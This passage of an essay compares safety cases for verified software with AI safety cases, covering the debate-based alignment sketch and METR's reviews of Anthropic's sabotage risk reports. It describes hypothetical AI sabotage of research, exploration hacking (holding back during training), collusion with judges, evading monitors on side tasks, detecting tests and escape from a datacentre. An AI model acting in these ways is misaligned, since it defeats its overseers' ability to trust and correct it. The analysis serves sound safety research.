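Another bug was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. If one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function had been proved to compute the right list, but the proof assumed unlimited memory. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to keep working when something fails.

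Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none is encouraging. For comparison, they examined a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs, and 12 of about 550 reports concerned protocols. At that rate, a sample of 16 bugs has a 70 percent chance of containing no protocol bugs, even if verification makes no difference. However, most of the reports were about storage and management tools, which the prototypes largely lacked. Among reports about communication, recovery, logging and protocols, 12 of 58 concerned protocols. At this higher rate, the chance that none of the 11 bugs in the running servers would be a protocol bug is about 8 percent. The counts alone are therefore only moderate evidence that the proofs worked, and the long unsuccessful search is probably better evidence.

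Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, also objected that nobody had made the useful comparison, between verified systems and systems whose developers spent the same effort on other ways of finding bugs. Yang's study ran the same tests on verified and unverified compilers, which makes it stronger in one respect, but it didn't control for effort either.

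Newer evidence is mostly about programs that follow a verified design without being verified themselves. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Antithesis argues that a formal specification is a good start, but that the program is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found.

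### Where the faults were, and where people looked

The written safety cases often got both facts and inferences wrong, whereas the known faults in the verified programs were outside the checked reasoning. Part of this difference comes from what each study looked for. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the reasoning, not the facts. Haddon-Cave started from a fire and worked back to the facts that would have prevented it. Fonseca and colleagues left out bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core of the provers. Yang's tests are the best evidence that machine checking itself makes a difference, because the random programs exercised both the verified and unverified stages of CompCert.

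Reviewers can look for faults in verified software more easily because the faults are in the parts surrounding the verified code, which can be small. In the three distributed systems, the specification, the shim layer and the auxiliary tools were typically a few hundred lines each, so testing them is much less work than reading the proofs. The toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

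One of their methods, breaking a program on purpose to see whether its proof fails, would also suit a prose safety case. IronFleet's servers recognize duplicate requests, so that a shopper doesn't pay twice if the network delivers a payment request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, so the specification evidently did not require it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and had never meant to guarantee the feature, but a customer who read only that the program was "verified" could easily have assumed that they did.

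A safety reviewer can do the same on paper by crossing out one safeguard at a time and asking whether the conclusion still follows. If the conclusion no longer follows, someone should check that the safeguard exists. On the Nimrod, that would have meant opening the bay and looking for a fire suppression system. If the conclusion still follows, the argument doesn't depend on that safeguard, and the reviewer may want to know why it is there.

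## AI safety cases: trial arguments and outside reviews

Nobody has yet completed a safety case arguing that a highly capable AI system is trustworthy because of how its developers trained it. The first detailed plan for one is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. A sketch lays out the whole argument before all the evidence for it exists. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques could support a strong argument of this kind, and they leave some evidence boxes in their diagrams blank.

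### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it might sabotage this research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for about 12 hours, doing what would otherwise take one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

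The developers train the agent by having two AI systems debate before a judge, using the prover-estimator protocol. They continue this training while the agent is in use, with debates about its answers and actions. The argument that it is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
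3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A reviewer can easily keep these four claims in mind and see that together they are enough. The difficulties are in the claims that support them.

**Playing well.** The first claim requires that good debaters of a practical size exist, which is a matter for mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a proof that a suitable opponent exists, but it may be enormous. Training must also have levelled off, which developers can see from the agent's rewards. Finally, it must have levelled off at the best play. The evidence for this is weak. A computer can quickly solve simpler games of this type if every situation fits in a table, but the situations in a debate don't.

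The agent might also hold back during training, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might be able to raise a decisive objection but never do so, to keep people from learning of it. Training cannot reward a move that the debater never makes. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but know of no robust method. They also say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main danger at this point, and this is one of the parts of the safety case they leave blank.

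Nobody can test the second claim, that the agent's answers are right, by comparing them with the truth, because debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path through them, which would take far too much computation to run. The claim then splits into two parts: that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

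Brown-Cohen and colleagues have proved a version of the first part for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions hold despite small errors about their parts. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show that arguments about AI research are stable, so this is another gap.

The second part has more varied problems. Human judges may share a bias, and the model that imitates them may do so badly or even collude with the debater. Some truths may have no step-by-step defence, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work. A debater could also use the same term in different senses in different parts of the argument. The full procedure might miss this, because its judges look only at the last claim on each path. The same fault could ruin the office assistant's safety case, in which two reviewers read "software flaws" differently. Some debate protocols penalize this inconsistency,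 but prover-estimator debate does not.

**Staying right, and doing little harm.** The third claim depends on continued training, so engineers would have to confirm that the training system works as designed. The fourth depends on the setting being "low-stakes". Let D be the most damage that one decision can do and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The setting is low-stakes if D × k is small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues suggest that over T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly trustworthy agent could be limited to roughly

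D × k × √T + D × ε × T,

where ε is the error rate that remains after training. The second term grows with every decision, because a fixed share of decisions is still wrong however long the agent has been in use.

The last step is to show that sabotage requires more bad decisions than the agent can make in one run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run contains 1,000 decisions, one in 1,000 is wrong on average, and sabotage requires ten bad decisions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and makes ten bad decisions in the tenth has the same average error rate, and its sabotage succeeds in one run out of ten. The calculation therefore needs to limit how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. Retraining may not provide that limit, because the agent Buhl and colleagues are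 considering misbehaves exactly where the judge can't catch it.

### Is the obstacle length or missing evidence?

| What someone has to show | How to check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters of a practical size exist | Formal proof | Partial, since the sizes may be impractical |
| Training has levelled off | Experiment | Easy to collect |
| Training can find the best play | Formal proof or experiment | Weak |
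| The agent didn't hold back in training | No known method | None |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure | Formal proof | A proof for stable arguments, on average |
| Arguments about AI research are stable | No known method | None |
| The full procedure finds the truth | Theory and expert judgement | Several open objections |
| The judges make few systematic errors | Experiment where the answers are known, expert judgement elsewhere | Little |
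| Retraining keeps the error rate down | Inspection and experiment | None until someone builds the system |
| Sabotage takes many bad decisions | Expert judgement | None until someone studies a real system |
| The agent can't make that many in one run | Calculation | Depends on the rows above |
| The list of dangers is complete | Expert judgement | None until someone studies a real system |

The obstacle in nearly every row is missing evidence. None of the twelve claims needs an argument too long for a person to read, and only three are candidates for a formal proof. The full procedure, however, is far too long for anyone to carry out, and turning an agent's intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments might require trees so large that training would take too long. The safety case is short because it leaves the long arguments to the debaters, but the reviewer then has to believe a dozen claims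 about the debaters, and nobody yet knows how to support some of those claims.

A finished version would be longer, because Buhl and colleagues work out the argument only for research sabotage and leave aside two other dangers, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. They also leave out the argument covering a second copy of the model, which advises the developers. The whole approach fails where a single bad decision could be catastrophic, because neither the third nor the fourth claim would hold.

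### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

Documents of this kind exist for models much less capable than the imagined agent. In 2025 Anthropic published one about its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with four authors and an internal review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

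METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this report and several later ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the pilot, whose main subject was the model Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) asks whether the same model could automate dangerous kinds of research. METR dropped some of its objections when Anthropic revised the first two reports, and others because it expected Anthropic to revise the third:

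| Report | Review began | Review finished | Change in METR's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Claude Opus 4 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | From 23 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 8 removed |
| Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 2 removed in anticipation of revisions |

METR had ten weeks for the pilot but only two to write its first draft on Opus 4.6, which was already in public use. It published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers, which makes sense because only that review shows how good the argument was before outsiders helped improve it.

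The reviewers saw far more than the public did. For the pilot, they had the full, unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data, and answers to their written questions. They also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that no one had ever seen the model underperform on purpose. They then asked to interview employees who had not read the company's answers, but could interview only one. For Opus 4.6, they asked more than two dozen questions.

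Anthropic could veto publication of these reviews of its 2026 reports but didn't. METR was free throughout to tell the public that it was reviewing the reports, which limited the veto's power because people would have noticed if a review never appeared.

METR's reviews of the pilot and of the Opus 4.6 report are 22 and 23 pages long. Anthropic's risk reports have grown from more than 100 pages in February 2026 to 186 in August. A specialist could read either in a few days, so neither is too long for one reader, unlike the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But someone who reads all 186 pages still won't have seen the test data, training records or employees' answers on which the argument rests.

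### What the reviewers' questions changed

METR helped most by asking for details. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, which works less well if training has put pressure on the model to make that reasoning look good. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure on its model was negligible. When METR asked for more details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Careful reading alone would not have uncovered this, because nothing in the text contradicted the first answer.

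A private answer can also make a reviewer trust other evidence less. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the result, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

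The report's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of the 16 thought so. But three had first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five, and four changed their answers. METR learned that the fifth had never directly answered the question.

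The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 percent, the result would have been unanimous, even though 40 percent is not a very low risk. "None of the 16 thought so" is easy to remember, but a reader can't judge from it whether the claim holds.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. The report reached the right conclusion with an inadequate argument, and in the experiments on finding flaws, both experts and AI models found this combination the hardest to spot. METR had seven weeks and access to private material when it spotted the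 problem.

A company can't use evidence from months of public use to make a decision that has to come before release. Public use also provides no evidence about a model that the company keeps for itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it has such a model, Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release.

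The same article mainly reports that Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, were not running on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Like the Nimrod's lack of a fire suppression system, this is a factual error that somebody could find by inspecting the system but not by studying the logic of a safety case.

### More access for reviewers, less evidence for the public

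The August 2026 report argues from eight claims that the risk from misaligned models is low, one step up from "very low" in February. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the third claim works. It is that a serious misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that this is unlikely.
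- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the actual training produced it.
- It is unlikely in view of the tests for misalignment.

None of the four legs is as strong as the claim they support. That can be legitimate in a multi-legged argument, but only if the legs don't fail together. These might if models can often tell that they are being tested. METR raised this worry about both earlier sabotage reports, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of this one.

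METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact this review but did neither. The company announced a new arrangement on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's, and SecureBio and Accenture also act as evaluators.

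METR then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. With much better access, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. The review appeared nearly four months later, too late to influence decisions about those models in July.

When Anthropic released METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR had seen less in the pilot a year earlier, but the redactions were small and it considered them justified. Readers now have to take more of the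 review on trust.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the text, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was compatible with the private estimate, but its readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was.

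Other arrangements give the developer less control. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none had the right to approve its publication, though METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the company's management and elects some of its directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

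### Are these documents really safety cases?

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That justification holds only if AI researchers also use the methods behind the record.

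Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests didn't find anything wrong. Engineers are supposed to start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because people made careful decisions at every stage of its development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that links evidence directly to a claim, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. In the office assistant's safety case, that argument would have to explain why 300 failed attacks show that no attack can succeed.

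Some researchers have proposed a separate safety case for the first phase of a model's training. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing the work this neatly because the phases affect one another. They also object to the suggestion that a company's safety culture matters mainly for weak systems, since a more dangerous system seems to need a more careful organization.

These criticisms apply less to the debate sketch, which starts from how developers would train the agent. But the sketch also shows why few AI safety cases start there. An engine designer can calculate what a thicker blade will do, but nobody can yet calculate whether a training method will make a model hold back, so an argument from training soon reaches a step that nobody can fill in. Developers test the finished model partly because they lack this knowledge.

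Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that a safety case outsiders can audit is much harder to produce than evidence that would convince a well-informed expert. METR's experience with Opus 4.6 supports him. The reviewers were persuaded largely by their own tests and by months of public use, which were not part of the report's argument. An expert can weigh such evidence without fitting it into a tree of claims, but everyone else then has to trust the expert. Another expert can't easily repeat the judgement because most of the evidence is redacted.

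Greenblatt also worries about how writing a safety case affects its writers, a concern similar to Leveson's charge of confirmation bias. He would rather have companies concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore objecting to bad safety cases.

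The employee survey shows how the bias could work without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a dangerous level of capability, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. If two employees had misread the question and overstated the risk, and two others had misread it and understated the risk, contacting only the first two would correct half the mistakes and shift the result towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that the conversations strongly pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. Anthropic could easily remove this source of bias by also following up with a random sample of employees.

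*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further than Greenblatt. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should spend less effort auditing claims and more producing evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Readers could then form their own view and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. The redactions in METR's October assessment show that practice is still far from this, even when the evaluator wants to publish.

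### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, "guaranteed safe AI", which would avoid most of these judgements by proving safety mathematically. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world that the AI system acts on, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system's actions meet the specification in that model. The proof could be as long as necessary, because a small program would check it.

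An AI system that runs a city's water supply, for example, might have a world model that describes how chlorine spreads through the pipes and a specification that sets limits on the chlorine concentration at every tap. Each time the system proposes a plan, it has to supply a proof that the plan keeps to those limits. The engineers need to know that the model describes the pipes accurately, but they don't need to trust the system or read the proof.

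Andrew Dickson's central criticism, also made in 2024, was that a proof establishes something about a model and not about the world. For the dangers that people worry about most, such as an AI system designing a new disease, a useful model would have to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in a human body, and nobody has such a model or the measurements to put into it. He also argued that verifying a proof about a physical system requires someone to inspect the actual installation. Formal methods are useful for well-specified software, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic has also been sceptical that they can provide such guarantees about AI systems in the open world.

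The proposal allows for some of this. A world model can include uncertainty, and the proof can put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. But the limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model, and if the model leaves out a corroded pipe, the proof will not account for it. The known faults in verified operating systems and compilers also came from differences between the model and the machine. AI systems that can quickly write long proofs remove what used to be a major difficulty with the proposal, but they don't supply a correct model of the world.

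The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. A water company can measure its pipes, test the model against them and have people inspect the plant. The same methods would give much less assurance about a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list the situations it will face or say exactly which outcomes count as harm.

### When AI systems write or review the safety argument

The debate sketch assumes that AI agents will do safety research, and the August risk report already includes a small example of this. A section of about two pages contains Claude's review of the misalignment argument, which is about the Claude model family.

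If Claude points to a particular mistake in the risk report, a person can check the passage and decide whether it is wrong, regardless of who found it. But Claude's approval of the argument should persuade readers only as far as they already trust Claude, and the report is supposed to justify that trust. A company could therefore collect objections from its own model fairly safely, as long as nobody counts the absence of objections as evidence that the argument is sound.

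Research results raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the sketch, a specially trained version of the agent checks each finished paper. Developers use the paper only if it passes several debates about questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues concede that this may miss a paper in which every sentence is true but the whole is misleading. They also worry about many small distortions over a long period, each too minor to catch. Repeating the debate protects against random mistakes but not against errors the judge makes every time.

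In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for important checks and have people verify their accuracy. Different models are less likely to share a blind spot or collude. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A result that a person can reproduce, such as an experiment with published code or a proof that a kernel accepts, doesn't depend on any of the models being honest. Much of the evidence in the sketch would not be reproducible, particularly expert judgements about how many bad decisions sabotage would take and whether the list of dangers is complete.
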